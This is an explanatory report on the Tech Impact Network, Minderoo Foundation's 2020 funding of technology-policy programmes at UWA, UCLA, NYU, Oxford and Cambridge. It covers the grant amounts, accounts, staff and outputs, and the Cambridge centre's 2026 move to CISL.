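# The university technology and policy centres funded by Minderoo Foundation

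## What is the Tech Impact Network, and how was it meant to work?

The Tech Impact Network is a group of five university programmes in Britain, Australia and the United States that study the power of large technology companies. Minderoo Foundation, a charity in Perth, Western Australia, announced the network in August 2020 and funded all five members. The foundation intended the research to lead to new laws, stronger protection for workers and a change in how the public thinks about the purpose of technology.

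Andrew Forrest, who founded the iron-ore company Fortescue, and Nicola Forrest set up Minderoo Foundation in 2001. According to Minderoo Foundation (2021), its money comes from Tattarang, the family's business group, and from dividends on Fortescue shares. The foundation's *Financial Report 2024/2025* (2025) lists a corpus (the invested capital that funds its giving) of A$7.0 billion on 30 June 2025, including A$3.7 billion in Fortescue stock. That stock brought in A$487.9 million of the year's A$661.4 million investment income. Grants and donations came to A$258.7 million, almost double the previous year's total.

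Minderoo Foundation was much smaller when it launched the network. According to its *Annual Report 2020* (2020), it had net assets of A$1.87 billion in mid-2020 and had spent A$88.3 million on projects and partnerships in the preceding year.

### The 2020 launch

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) made its award public on Thursday 13 August 2020, as reported in MyNewsLA's *UCLA Receives $2.9 Million for Initiative on Technology and Power* (2020). The University of Western Australia (UWA) followed on 14 August. The figure for the whole network comes from Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global ‘Tech Impact Network’*, a launch notice reposted on a South African website. It puts the "initial grants" at A$20 million, or US$14 million at a rate of about US$0.70 to the Australian dollar. These are the five members and their hosts:

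- **Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD):** University of Cambridge, in the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities.
- **Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab:** UWA Law School. Three other Australian bodies ran projects linked to the lab: the Academy of Science, the Australian National University and the University of Sydney.
- **Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power:** UCLA, in the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry.
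- **Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society:** New York University (NYU); the launch notice gives no department.
- **Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance:** University of Oxford, in the Institute for Ethics in AI.

The notice's phrase "five new centers" is an overstatement, because Oxford's member is a fund for small grants and UCLA's is a research hub within a center that already existed.

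In the launch notice, five years is the period over which the network would "incubate" research and reform, not the length of any grant. The announcement does not indicate that Minderoo paid out the A$20 million in equal instalments of A$4 million a year, and the word "initial" left room for more.

The A$20 million figure comes only from the launch notice, and Minderoo's accounts do not confirm it. Frontier Technology, the foundation's programme on the technology industry and the network's parent, spent A$7,566,011 in the year to June 2020, up from A$205,374 the year before. The 2020 financial year ended about six weeks before the launch, but Minderoo attributed part of the whole foundation's higher spending that year to "funding networks to take on the lawlessness in the technology industry", so it had probably booked some of the network's money by then. The accounts give only a total for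 Frontier Technology, so the amount is unclear. Their note on forward commitments lists only one university, UWA, and that commitment was already running in 2019.

### From critics to laws

Minderoo's case for the network started with a complaint about who pays for research. Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, said in Social TV's notice that Minderoo had surveyed work around the world on the ethics of digital technology and artificial intelligence and noticed "a massive problem of industry capture". Industry capture is the charge that technology companies shape research about themselves by paying for it. David thought the experts and activists who had kept criticising the industry despite this lacked support, amplification and "connectivity".

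David offered no figures on how much of the field companies fund, so this is only a funder's view. Researchers who replace company money with foundation money still depend on a funder, in this case one with firm opinions about the subject. Minderoo's fortune comes from mining rather than from the companies under study, but the foundation had some ties to the technology industry. Andrew Liveris, who joined its board in January 2020, was also a director of IBM, and in its 2021 annual report the foundation thanked Amazon Web Services among its collaborators and donors. Neither tie is evidence of influence on the network's research.

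Minderoo's model was to choose established critics first and fund their work at universities, where they would have posts, students and academic standing. Its 2020 report named four of them: Meredith Whittaker at NYU, Safiya Noble at UCLA, Julia Powles at UWA and John Naughton at Cambridge. Whittaker told the foundation that technology monopolies had more power than most nation states. Naughton argued that regulators now understood where to apply pressure: "The pinch point is the business model." Minderoo already shared the critics' diagnosis and was paying for them to do further work. Oxford was the exception, because its fund was for experimental grants across many disciplines and the recipients were not chosen in advance.

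The next step was to connect the critics. Naughton thought the benefit was that the centres could work with each other and with peers around the world. Minderoo provided some common publicity, including "Future Says_", an online space for sharing knowledge about technology in the public interest, and five explainer videos from a Los Angeles production company.

The UWA lab in Perth was to "coordinate and lead a global project" with the other four universities, according to University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges in the tech* (2020). Minderoo called the lab the "lighthouse centre" for all Frontier Technology research, and the lab led the first round of what the foundation described as legal innovation projects. Its director, Powles, was also the "architect of the Tech Impact Network", according to University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge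 Fund in AI Governance launched*. Having the network's designer run its coordinating lab in the funder's home city was efficient, and it concentrated much of the network's direction in one place.

The last step was reform, for which the foundation's Frontier Technology unit was to become a "knowledge-transfer organisation" and an advocate. Members would produce evidence and proposals, and the foundation would help present them to legislators and the public. This was the least detailed part of the published plan. Minderoo did not explain who would choose which proposals to promote, or what obligations, if any, academic members would have to a campaign.

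Three themes organised the work:

- **Tackling lawlessness.** The aim was to increase the number of jurisdictions with laws, policies and governance practices that control big technology companies and protect human rights. The UWA lab took up this theme.
- **Empowering workers.** Minderoo would give expertise and support to existing workers' rights organisations in "hotspot" locations around the world. At the launch it released *AI @ Work*, a report led by Gina Neff, then of the Oxford Internet Institute and later head of the Cambridge centre.
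- **Reimagining technology.** Art, communications and community projects would change the public's picture of the future. "We need theatre, we need poetry", Powles said in University of Oxford's notice.

The lab, now called the UWA Tech & Policy Lab, defines "lawlessness" to mean that no jurisdiction in the world has laws, policies and institutions that govern the technology ecosystem effectively. By this definition, a country can have many technology laws and still be lawless if those laws don't work.

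Only the first of the three aims can readily be counted, and Minderoo published neither a starting number of jurisdictions nor a target. Any count would also depend heavily on how the person counting interpreted "effectively". Oxford's notice was bolder than the annual report and described experts banding together to tackle lawlessness "within the next five years", a period that ended in August 2025. The lab has since been renamed, but its page still says it exists because no jurisdiction is effectively governed.

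### What became of the network at the foundation

In its 2021 annual report, Minderoo Foundation listed "Transparency, Accountability and Rights" as Frontier Technology's areas of focus instead of the three themes. The chapter on the programme mentions an "international network of universities and partners" but does not use the name Tech Impact Network. Its list of collaborators still includes all five universities, along with the Australian Academy of Science, the Brookings Institution (a think tank in Washington), the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio and Thorn, an American organisation that works against the sexual exploitation of children.

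Both achievements that Minderoo described that year came from outside the network. Frontier Technology had commissioned research from the advocacy group Reset Australia, and this research found that Facebook let advertisers target children as young as 13, including with advertisements for vaping, gambling and alcohol. A United States senator later cited it in a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Frontier Technology also supported Ifeoma Ozoma, a whistleblower from the social media company Pinterest, in co-sponsoring California's Silenced No More Act. The act, which the governor signed in October 2021, restricts non-disclosure agreements that silence victims of discrimination and harassment at work.

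Both are examples of the reform step working quickly, but neither account credits a member of the network. That omission is weak evidence of the quality of the members' research, since annual reports highlight successes and academic work is slow. It is a better indication of where the foundation was finding results it could display. Minderoo as a whole was moving the same way, and reported "a shift in focus towards advocacy work" across its programmes and an interest in strategic litigation.

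The shift went further over the next year. In November 2021, The Market Online reported that Frontier Technology would help 18 small Australian news publishers, with a combined annual turnover below A$10 million, to bargain jointly with Google and Facebook after individual talks had failed. Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022), a chapter of that year's annual report, reports that the group had since reached a commercial agreement with Google. The programme's mission was now to "dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society". Its methods included shareholder resolutions, support for whistleblowers and pressure for digital protections in trade negotiations. It was also setting up the XR30 Knowledge Fund to study how the "metaverse" of immersive online worlds might affect health, particularly that of women and children. Minderoo was also supporting a project to design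 an AI accountability framework against discrimination. The chapter mentions the universities only once, as part of "a global network of universities and partners", and names none of them.

The network's name stayed in use longer in Cambridge. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* quotes a statement in which Andrew Forrest used it when Neff took over the centre there. The last dated use is in a June 2022 report, where the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2022) still introduced itself as the first of the research centres in the Tech Impact Network. The name has probably lapsed, though the foundation seems not to have announced this.

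The network's membership is harder to establish than its name, because there was no membership list once Minderoo stopped listing it as a network. The 2021 and 2022 chapters on Frontier Technology contain no announcement of a sixth member or of any of the five leaving. Brookings, ITS Rio and Thorn were collaborators of the wider programme, a looser relationship than membership.

Technology has since become a minor theme at the foundation. In early December 2026, Minderoo Foundation's homepage listed four focus areas: Communities, Gender Equality, Natural Ecosystems and Impact Missions. It did not mention Frontier Technology or artificial intelligence, though work on technology would fit most naturally under Impact Missions, described as an "agile response to existential threats and urgent challenges". Recent announcements concern climate, nature and community life. In November 2026, Minderoo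 committed A$10 million to nature protection across the Commonwealth and A$9 million to a climate science and emissions project, each about half of what it announced for the whole network in 2020.

Minderoo Foundation still works on AI. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes national research that the foundation commissioned on how Australians see AI, in order to shape policy. The headline finding was that Australians want "a balanced approach to AI". This is much milder in tone than the talk of a lawless frontier in 2020, although it summarises public opinion and may not be the foundation's own position. Commissioning a study of attitudes also differs from funding posts for critics inside universities. The 2024/25 accounts don't show what the research cost, because they divide spending by type, such as grants, donations and wages, whereas the 2020 accounts had a line for each programme.

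Minderoo Foundation's clearest technology commitment of 2026 grew out of Walk Free, its campaign against modern slavery, rather than its old theme of empowering workers, which it resembles. On 4 June, according to the foundation's *Media Releases*, it announced its backing for a venture fund that invests in tools for tracing supply chains and improving conditions for workers. "Technology should strengthen human dignity, not undermine it", the foundation's chief executive, John Hartman, said in the release. The fund's manager, Working Capital Fund, was already in Minderoo's portfolio in 2021, when the foundation classed the investment under Walk Free.

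## What did the programmes at Western Australia, UCLA, NYU and Oxford receive?

The published amounts are $4.8 million for UWA and $2.9 million for UCLA, but neither university said how many years the money was meant to cover. No amount has been found for NYU or Oxford, and it isn't certain who ran the programme at NYU.

| Member | Announced amount | Stated duration | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
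| UWA lab | $4.8 million, almost certainly Australian dollars | None at launch; UWA later dated the gifts to 2020 and 2021 | Open, without Minderoo's name or money |
| UCLA initiative | US$2.9 million | "Multi-year" | Parent centre open; initiative unclear |
| NYU initiative | None found | None found | Last mentioned in 2022 |
| Oxford fund | None found | None for the fund as a whole | Last known deadline in May 2022 |

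### The lab at Western Australia

The lab began work in UWA's Law School in October 2020, with Julia Powles as director and Jacqueline Alderson as technical director. Powles, a scholar of privacy and internet governance, had joined UWA the year before. She had previously worked at NYU and Cambridge, which both became hosts in the network. Alderson worked in machine learning and data science, applied mostly to health and sport.

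The University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020) gives Minderoo's support as "$4.8 million" without naming the currency. The figure is probably in Australian dollars, since the university and the charity are both Australian. If so, the lab got just under a quarter of the A$20 million that Minderoo announced for the whole network.

The money was for a core team in Perth, including research fellows and PhD students on full scholarships, and for a project fund to start work with researchers elsewhere in Australia and the region. UWA did not publish a budget, so the split between the team and the fund is unknown.

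The first three projects were led from outside UWA. Kimberlee Weatherall at the University of Sydney worked on private law remedies, the claims that people can bring against companies and each other. Will Bateman at the Australian National University worked on public law protections, which concern the powers and duties of government. The Australian Academy of Science looked at data governance in professional sport.

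Neither UWA nor Minderoo said that the $4.8 million paid for these projects. UWA called them the lab's own projects, and its announcement described a fund for this kind of work, but Social TV's launch notice called them "associated projects", which could mean separate grants. Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists the Academy as a collaborator of Frontier Technology in its own right, alongside the UWA lab, but doesn't list Sydney or the Australian National University. The project fund therefore looks like the more probable source for the two universities, while the Academy may have had its own agreement with the foundation.

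The duration of the funding is equally unclear. The University of Western Australia's *UWA Tech & Policy Lab* describes the money as "independent gift funding" that the earlier Minderoo lab received "in 2020 and 2021". Those could be the years when Minderoo paid or the years the gifts were meant to cover. PhD scholarships usually run for three years or more, so the lab must have either saved some of the money or found support for its students elsewhere. In any case, the lab received its last gift from Minderoo in the second calendar year, although it was supposed to coordinate a five-year network.

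Minderoo's accounts record funding for UWA but don't tie any of it to the lab. Minderoo Foundation's *2020/21 Financial Report* (2021) lists a liability of A$14.9 million under a donation agreement with UWA and a commitment to the university of A$11.5 million over the next two years. The corresponding figures a year earlier, before the lab existed, were higher, at A$33.3 million and A$18.0 million. UWA also had other work with Minderoo, such as a planned centre for marine genomics.

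The lab's clearest achievement is surviving the loss of its first funder. By December 2021 Minderoo was already listing it as the "UWA Tech and Policy Lab", and UWA now states that neither the lab nor its researchers are still affiliated with the foundation. In August 2023 the lab and IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, won A$494,220 from Australia's foreign affairs department for an international consortium (University of Western Australia, *Funding boost to help develop ethical frameworks for tech innovation*, 2023). It was the largest of six awards in that round. The consortium was to study how governments use funding, procurement, registration and regulation to make technology companies behave ethically. Three months later UWA recognised the lab as a Strategic Research Centre. It has about 20 researchers, staff and affiliates.

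There is also some evidence of influence on policy. Julia Powles of the University of Western Australia lists seats on federal advisory bodies for robotics, responsible AI, and copyright and AI, and on the committee steering Western Australia's privacy and information-sharing reforms. The network's founders wanted this sort of access, but holding an advisory seat is much less than changing the law. All of these appointments date from 2022 or later, after Minderoo's gifts. Powles also co-chaired the Academy of Science's expert group on data in professional sport from 2020 to 2022, so the lab's director helped lead at least one of the "externally-led" projects.

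Powles left the lab in 2025 and now runs the Institute for Technology, Law & Policy at UCLA.

### The initiative at UCLA

UCLA's programme was new and was part of the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry (C2i2), which Safiya Umoja Noble and Sarah T. Roberts had founded and directed together. They also led the programme. UCLA announced that Minderoo had selected the centre as one of several recipients and awarded it $2.9 million. The local news site MyNewsLA repeated the amount, as did UCLA's *Congratulations Prof Safiya Noble!* (2020) a few days after the announcement. In all three, the figure comes from the university.

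UCLA did not state the currency, but it must be US dollars. At the exchange rate at launch, about US$0.70 to the Australian dollar, the award was worth about A$4.1 million, or a fifth of the network's total. This was a little less than UWA received, and UWA had to set up a lab from scratch.

UCLA's announcement gave no end date. Sweeney's *Joining the C2i2s scholarly council* calls the initiative "multi-year", which is the closest indication of its duration. Sweeney was joining the centre's Scholars Council, a group of academics, artists and activists, and may have taken the word from the centre. Noble hoped the award would be "the first of many transformational investments".

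The money was to create a hub for research on technology, power and society. Sweeney quotes the centre as saying that the initiative would "create new paradigms for the public to understand the harms of tech platforms". It would do the same for predictive technologies, content driven by advertising algorithms and the work of digital labourers. These aims are broad, and UCLA announced no list of projects, posts or publications that anyone could check the spending against.

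The Scholars Council is the only concrete product mentioned alongside the award, and it is unclear whether Minderoo paid for it. The centre's later research is even harder to credit to the foundation, because other funders soon arrived. UCLA reported that C2i2 received a gift from the Archewell Foundation, the charity of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Ford Foundation's *University of California, Los Angeles* records a grant of US$400,000 for the centre's core costs from October 2021 to September 2023. Ford's entry also gives the approval date, while Minderoo seems to have published no comparable record of its own award, which was seven times as large.

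Noble and Roberts now lead separate centres at UCLA. The University of Western Australia lists Roberts as head of C2i2 and Noble as head of the Center on Race & Digital Justice, and counts both among its lab's collaborators. InfluenceWatch's *Center for Critical Internet Inquiry*, an entry in a conservative directory of advocacy groups, connects Roberts but not Noble with the Minderoo initiative. So the centre that received the award still exists, and the UWA lab still works with it. It's less clear whether anything at UCLA still uses the initiative's name or whether any of the US$2.9 million remains.

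### The initiative at NYU

There is very little record of the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society. Social TV's notice gives its name and university, and Oxford still listed it as part of the network in spring 2022. Neither source gives a department, director, funding amount or duration. In Minderoo's own list of collaborators for 2021, the entry reads only "New York University".

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had helped to organise workers there, probably led the initiative. Minderoo's 2020 report presented Whittaker as its critic at NYU, where Whittaker held the title of Minderoo Research Professor. The title appears in three biographies called *Meredith Whittaker*, published by The Nation, the OECD (for a 2021 conference) and the women-in-computing organisation AnitaB.org. The AnitaB.org biography also lists a job as senior adviser on AI to the chair of the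 Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator. That job began in November 2021, so Whittaker must have been using the title at least until then. None of the three biographies mentions the initiative.

Whittaker was also faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI that she had co-founded at NYU, so readers may assume that AI Now was the member. The institute probably received money from Minderoo. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute* lists the foundation among its past funders, citing the June 2024 version of the institute's own website. InfluenceWatch is a secondary source, and its entry dates the institute to 2007, ten years too early, but it had little reason to invent this detail. The entry gives no amount or year for the funding.

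A past grant to AI Now does not show that AI Now was the Minderoo Initiative. The biographies list the professorship and the directorship as separate posts, and it would be odd to announce an institute that had existed since 2017 as a new centre in 2020. Perhaps the initiative was Minderoo's name for the professorship and the research around it. It could also have been a project within AI Now, or a separate grant that never produced much of an organisation. The first explanation needs the fewest assumptions, but it is a guess that a single document from NYU or Minderoo could disprove.

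The same list of past funders includes Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Minderoo had justified the network by pointing to industry capture, yet AI Now, one of its probable grantees, had taken money from technology companies. The institute says it now accepts nothing from corporate donors and does not let funders dictate its research or findings.

If the money paid for Whittaker's post, her work is the closest thing to a result. In January 2021 *The Nation* published an essay by Nantina Vgontzas and Whittaker arguing that the left must compete for control of the algorithms, data and infrastructure that shape people's lives. Her appointment at the Federal Trade Commission brought a sharp critic of the technology industry into one of its main regulators. It is impossible to say how much Minderoo contributed to the essay or the appointment, since Whittaker was already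 well known when the foundation chose her.

Whittaker held the Minderoo professorship before she became president of the messaging service Signal, according to the Wheeler Centre's *Meredith Whittaker*. AI Now has operated independently since mid-2022 and is now a non-profit, with Whittaker as chief advisor. The initiative has no visible successor at NYU and has probably ended.

### The challenge fund at Oxford

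Oxford's programme was a fund that made small grants. It belonged to the Institute for Ethics in AI, and TORCH, the university's humanities research centre, handled the applications. The university attributed the fund to "a gift from the Minderoo Foundation" but didn't disclose the size or name an academic director. Nigel Shadbolt, who chaired the institute's steering group, welcomed the gift on the institute's behalf, but that isn't evidence that Shadbolt ran the fund.

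The purpose was to widen AI ethics beyond its usual disciplines, through research and public projects in fields such as history, art, performance and linguistics. TORCH's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance*, the call for 2021, offered three sizes of grant:

- **Micro:** up to £500 for as long as six months, mainly for students.
- **Small:** up to £3,000 for as long as 12 months.
- **Medium:** up to £10,000 for as long as 24 months.

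The call had deadlines in May, August and November 2021. Oxford researchers and students, including undergraduates, could lead projects and bring in outside partners. TORCH was willing to fund experimental book clubs, comedy, dance, exhibitions and prototypes, and efforts to help affected communities take part in making technology policy.

These grants are far smaller than the awards at UWA and UCLA. A hundred of the largest would total £1 million. Oxford's gift was therefore probably modest, unless the university planned a very large number of grants or spent heavily on something else.

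The next year's call, TORCH's *AI Governance Fund*, kept the three existing grant sizes and added a larger one of up to £25,000 for projects that could run for two years or more. TORCH also took Minderoo's name out of the main title but still named the foundation as the funder. TORCH gave no reason for adding the larger grants. The smaller ones may not have used the gift quickly enough, or applicants may have asked for more than £10,000 would cover.

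TORCH had made some awards by 2021, since both calls referred applicants to examples of projects that the fund already supported. No list of those projects has turned up, and a separate TORCH page on the fund has only the line ["Awarded projects announced shortly"]. Without titles or recipients, it is unclear whether the fund mostly paid for research, performances or student events.

The deadline for the 2022 call was 6 May, with later dates "to be confirmed". No further call has come to light, so the fund has probably closed to applicants. Its last large grants could still have run well into 2024, in which case the Oxford programme lasted longer than its short series of calls suggests.

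### Tax returns and accounts

American charities have to file public tax returns, but those of Minderoo's American company, USA Minderoo, Inc., do not give the missing NYU figure. In 2021 the company was still called Collaborate Against Cancer Inc., and the foundation's accounts list it under that name with the same tax number. Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits, classes it as a cancer charity formed in 2018. For the fiscal years 2021 and 2022 it filed only Form 990-N, a short return without financial details, which ProPublica says is for organisations with gross receipts below US$50,000.

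The company's fiscal year ends in June, so the 2021 return should cover the months after the network's launch. A company with receipts that small is very unlikely to have passed US$2.9 million on to UCLA. Its later returns are more detailed but don't help either. Grantable's *USA Minderoo Inc* lists two grants between 2023 and 2025, of US$33,436 and US$50,154. The larger went to a children's hospital in Chicago for work on sharing cancer data. Minderoo most likely paid its American members directly from Australia, and such payments would not appear in this company's returns. No gift record from NYU or Oxford has supplied the missing information either.

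Minderoo's Australian accounts are more useful because they put an upper limit on what the universities could have received by mid-2021. Minderoo Foundation spent A$8.24 million on Frontier Technology in the year to June 2021. It first reported A$7.57 million for the previous year, then restated this as A$8.36 million after it began allocating support costs to each programme. Even if the full A$16.6 million for the two years had gone to the five members, at least A$3 million of the announced A$20 million would have been outstanding in mid-2021. The true gap was larger, because the same budget paid for staff and for research by groups outside the network. This assumes that all of the universities' money came from the Frontier Technology budget, which seems likely but which the accounts do not confirm.

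Minderoo Foundation recorded A$12.3 million in grants outside Australia in the year to June 2021. This total covered all its programmes, including those on oceans and slavery, so any grants it recorded that year for UCLA, NYU, Oxford and Cambridge together could not have exceeded that amount.

If the UWA and UCLA awards were both part of the initial A$20 million, they took up about A$8.9 million of it at the launch exchange rate. That leaves around A$11 million for Cambridge, NYU and Oxford, and for any of the three Australian projects that Minderoo funded separately. The amount NYU and Oxford could have received from this depends mainly on Cambridge's share.

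## What has the Cambridge centre received, and for how long?

Only two amounts from Minderoo to the Cambridge centre are public: £800,000 in the year to March 2023, and a three-year gift of £3 million announced in July 2026. The centre started in 2020 with five years of Minderoo funding, but no total for that first grant has been found. Cambridge is the only member Minderoo is known to have funded again after the first round.

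### Founding and launch

John Naughton and Steven Connor founded MCTD in 2020 at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which brings together researchers from across Cambridge. Naughton was the *Observer*'s technology columnist and had helped to direct two earlier CRASSH projects, one on conspiracy theories and one on technology and democracy. Connor, a professor of English, was the director of CRASSH. CRASSH's *Fundraising Brochure 2021* (2021) presents the new centre as a continuation of the work on conspiracy theories.

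Naughton writes on the blog Memex 1.1 of "generous five-year funding" from Minderoo. A University of Cambridge page also calls MCTD a five-year programme. Neither gives the amount or the start date.

The university's page lists five areas of work. One was public ignorance about technology, which the centre hoped to reduce partly by training journalists with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *Observer*, and *The Economist*. The others were the future of work, the environmental cost of digital technology, trust in the industry, and digital tools that might revive democracy in Europe. By 2022 the centre had four themes, none devoted solely to the democratic tools.

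The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy formally launched in September 2021, about a year after Minderoo announced the network, with Gina Neff as executive director. Its *Annual report 2021-2022* calls the 12 months to March 2022 the "first full year in operation", with a team of eight. Because the centre started slowly, a grant that began in 2020 would have paid few salaries at first and could have lasted beyond 2025.

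The one figure from this early period is for the whole university. The University of Cambridge's *Section L*, a table of research sponsors, records £504,000 of income from two Minderoo grants in the year to July 2021, but doesn't name the projects. Some Minderoo money at Cambridge has gone to work unrelated to the centre, as the university's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS* lists two Minderoo projects on lethal heat and humidity. MCTD's share of the recorded income was therefore at most £504,000, and that figure excludes any gift that the university booked outside research income.

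### The accounts for 2022/23

The only full set of accounts found for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) is on the last page of its *Annual Report 2022-2023* and covers April 2022 to March 2023. The amounts below are rounded to the nearest pound.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance brought forward | £369,876 |
| Minderoo Foundation | £800,000 |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | £105,000 |
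| Bank interest | £7,570 |
| **Total available** | **£1,282,447** |
| Staff | £649,221 |
| Travel | £17,020 |
| Events | £12,163 |
| Project costs, including the website | £10,612 |
| Communications | £3,531 |
| **Total spending** | **£692,548** |
| **Balance carried forward** | **£589,899** |

Minderoo supplied about 88% of the year's new income (£800,000 of £912,570), and the Red Cross supplied nearly all of the rest. These figures exclude the opening balance, which the centre had received in earlier years.

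Staff costs made up 94% of the centre's spending. It spent less than £16,000 on events and communications combined, although it counted more than 45 events that year, many of them other organisations' conferences at which its researchers spoke. The accounts show no rent or university overheads. Either CRASSH absorbed those costs or they appear elsewhere, so the full cost of running the centre was probably higher than £692,548.

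Minderoo's contribution exceeded the centre's total spending by £107,000. The centre's balance grew by £220,000 over the year, and by March 2023 it could cover about ten months of spending at the same rate. Some of that balance probably belonged to the Red Cross project, which didn't have a full-time researcher until September 2023.

Much less information is available for the years on either side. The financial table in the web version of the 2021/22 report has headings but no numbers, and no PDF version has been found. The next year's accounts open with a balance of £369,876, so the centre finished 2021/22 with that amount in hand. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual Report 2023-2024* has no accounts page. Neither the 2020/21 nor the 2024/25 report from Minderoo Foundation has a line for Cambridge.

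### How large was the first grant?

There is no evidence that Minderoo paid in equal instalments, so multiplying £800,000 by five may not give the correct total. The team was still forming in 2020/21, when the university recorded at most £504,000 for the centre as research income from Minderoo. The foundation could have paid more in later years as the centre grew, or less as other funders arrived.

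Minderoo had probably given the centre at least £1.17 million by March 2023, on top of whatever the centre had spent by March 2022. This assumes that the opening balance in April 2022 was Minderoo's money, which is likely because the centre's report for the previous year mentions no other large funder. The upper limit is about A$11 million, the amount left in the launch budget after the UWA and UCLA awards, or roughly £6 million at the August 2020 rate of about £0.55 to the Australian dollar.

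Cambridge's first grant was probably between £1.2 million and £6 million. It could be very close to £6 million only if NYU and Oxford received almost nothing, and higher only if Minderoo added money after the launch. The gift agreement would show the exact amount.

### Other funders

From 2022/23 the centre began to attract money from elsewhere, mostly through large consortia, whose totals are not the centre's own income. Responsible AI UK, for example, is a £31 million programme of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's research funding body. The news that MCTD had joined is dated 14 June 2023 on CRASSH's *responsible AI* page. Neff chairs the programme's strategy group, which advises on how it awards grants to others. This influential position doesn't show that any particular part of the £31 million went to MCTD.

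| Project | Funder | Whole project | MCTD's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian Action Programme | International Committee of the Red Cross | None found | £105,000 in 2022/23 |
| Digital Good Network | Economic and Social Research Council, part of UKRI | £4 million over five years | None found |
| AI4Trust | Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme | None found | None found |
| Responsible AI UK | UKRI | £31 million | None found |

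The Red Cross money was for research on how digital technology affects humanitarian work and the people who depend on it. The Red Cross also paid for a shorter study of what those people think about how aid agencies use their data. The centre did not say how much it received for that study.

AI4Trust is a group of 17 organisations building tools to help journalists and policymakers deal with disinformation. MCTD leads its research on policy and "human-centred AI". The centre's staff have also worked on an index for judging how much good a digital product does, as part of the Digital Good Network, which the University of Sheffield leads.

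New staff are better evidence of the centre's actual income than consortium totals. By March 2024 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy had hired one full-time researcher for the Red Cross programme and another for AI4Trust, and its core team had grown from eight to ten. Individual researchers had also won smaller grants, including grants for a workshop on digital sovereignty and a study of how digital technology is changing support work for disabled people. Minderoo's share of the centre's income may well have fallen below 88% after 2022/23, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much without later accounts.

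### What the money produced

The accounts don't divide spending by project, so the cost of any one piece of work can't be determined. But Minderoo was paying for nearly everything during most of the period covered by the first two annual reports, so it is fair to credit the foundation with making that work possible.

The best-known example is the 2022 audit of police facial recognition. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow, developed minimum ethical and legal standards for police forces in England and Wales and used them to assess three British deployments of the technology. All three failed to meet the standards and, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, lacked many known practices for using large-scale data systems safely and ethically.

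The centre published the scorecard separately so that campaigners could audit other deployments, and the National Police Library added the report to its collection. The *Guardian* ran the findings as an exclusive, and other newspapers then covered them. When the reporting year ended, five months after publication, the centre was still talking to civil society groups about using the scorecard, and it did not claim any change in police practice in its annual report. The audit achieved less than reform, but it gave critics a usable test.

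The centre also worked on Britain's Online Safety Bill. In October 2021 it ran a workshop with the parliamentary committee examining the draft. Thirty-two people attended, from Parliament, government, the regulator, companies, universities and campaign groups. The centre then sent written evidence. By its own account, the committee took up many of its recommendations, including clearer definitions of harm and of the regulator's powers, though others were probably asking for the same things. Still, the committee had approached the centre only weeks after its formal launch, which is quick access for a new research group.

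A third project came closest to Minderoo's original theme of empowering workers. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, commissioned lawyers to draft a bill protecting workers from misuse of AI. Neff co-chaired the expert committee that advised on the bill, and MCTD staff handled the committee's administration. The bill was a proposal for legislators to adopt and had no legal force of its own.

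### The end of the first grant

What paid for the centre between the first five years and the 2026 gift is not publicly known. Even the length of the gap is uncertain, because it depends on when the five years began:

- If they ran from the network's launch in August 2020, they ended in August 2025, almost a year before the new gift.
- If they ran from April 2021, the start of the first full year, the gap was less than four months.
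- If they ran from the formal launch in September 2021, there was no gap at all.

The earliest date has some support. In its 2023/24 report, the centre described a conference planned for April 2024 as building on four years of work, so it was counting from 2020.

The centre stayed open in the meantime, and in November 2025 it published a report on generative AI and novelists. It most likely relied on unspent Minderoo money and project grants. It had a large balance in March 2023, and the five-year Digital Good Network, which it had joined by then, should still have been running. But project grants rarely pay for a director or a communications team, and two more years of growth could have used up the balance. Minderoo may also have extended the first grant or made a smaller payment without announcing it.

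### The 2026 gift and the move to CISL

On 20 July 2026 the centre announced that it was joining the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), the part of the university that works with businesses and policymakers. Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (2026) describes the partnership as "backed by" the new gift from Minderoo, which is to continue the centre's research on AI, digital technology and democratic institutions.

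The £3 million averages £1 million a year, a quarter more in cash terms than Minderoo gave in 2022/23. Prices have risen and the team has grown since then, so the real increase is smaller, if there is one. Some of the money may also go on overheads. Since July 2025, Minderoo Foundation's policy has been to cover indirect and administrative costs in new grant agreements, but it is unclear whether this applies to a gift to a university. The announcement gives no start date. If the three years began in July 2026, they will end in mid-2029.

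The gift shows that Minderoo still funds critical research on technology companies, even though it no longer lists technology among its focus areas. The change of host is harder to interpret. CRASSH is a humanities and social science centre, whereas CISL offers a network of business leaders. According to the announcement, the two will "help businesses navigate the AI transition". Neff called the move "another avenue for us to translate research into impact".

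This is a noticeable change of audience for a centre set up to challenge corporate power. It could be useful, since companies that buy and use AI have their own interests and can put pressure on suppliers in ways academics can't. It could also make the centre more careful about criticising firms that its host wants to keep as partners. There is no evidence yet of either effect. The announcement mentions no money from CISL's business partners, and the homepage of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy describes technology companies' "uncontrolled accumulation of power" as a major threat to democracy and the natural environment.

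## How were names, governance and selection tied to the funder?

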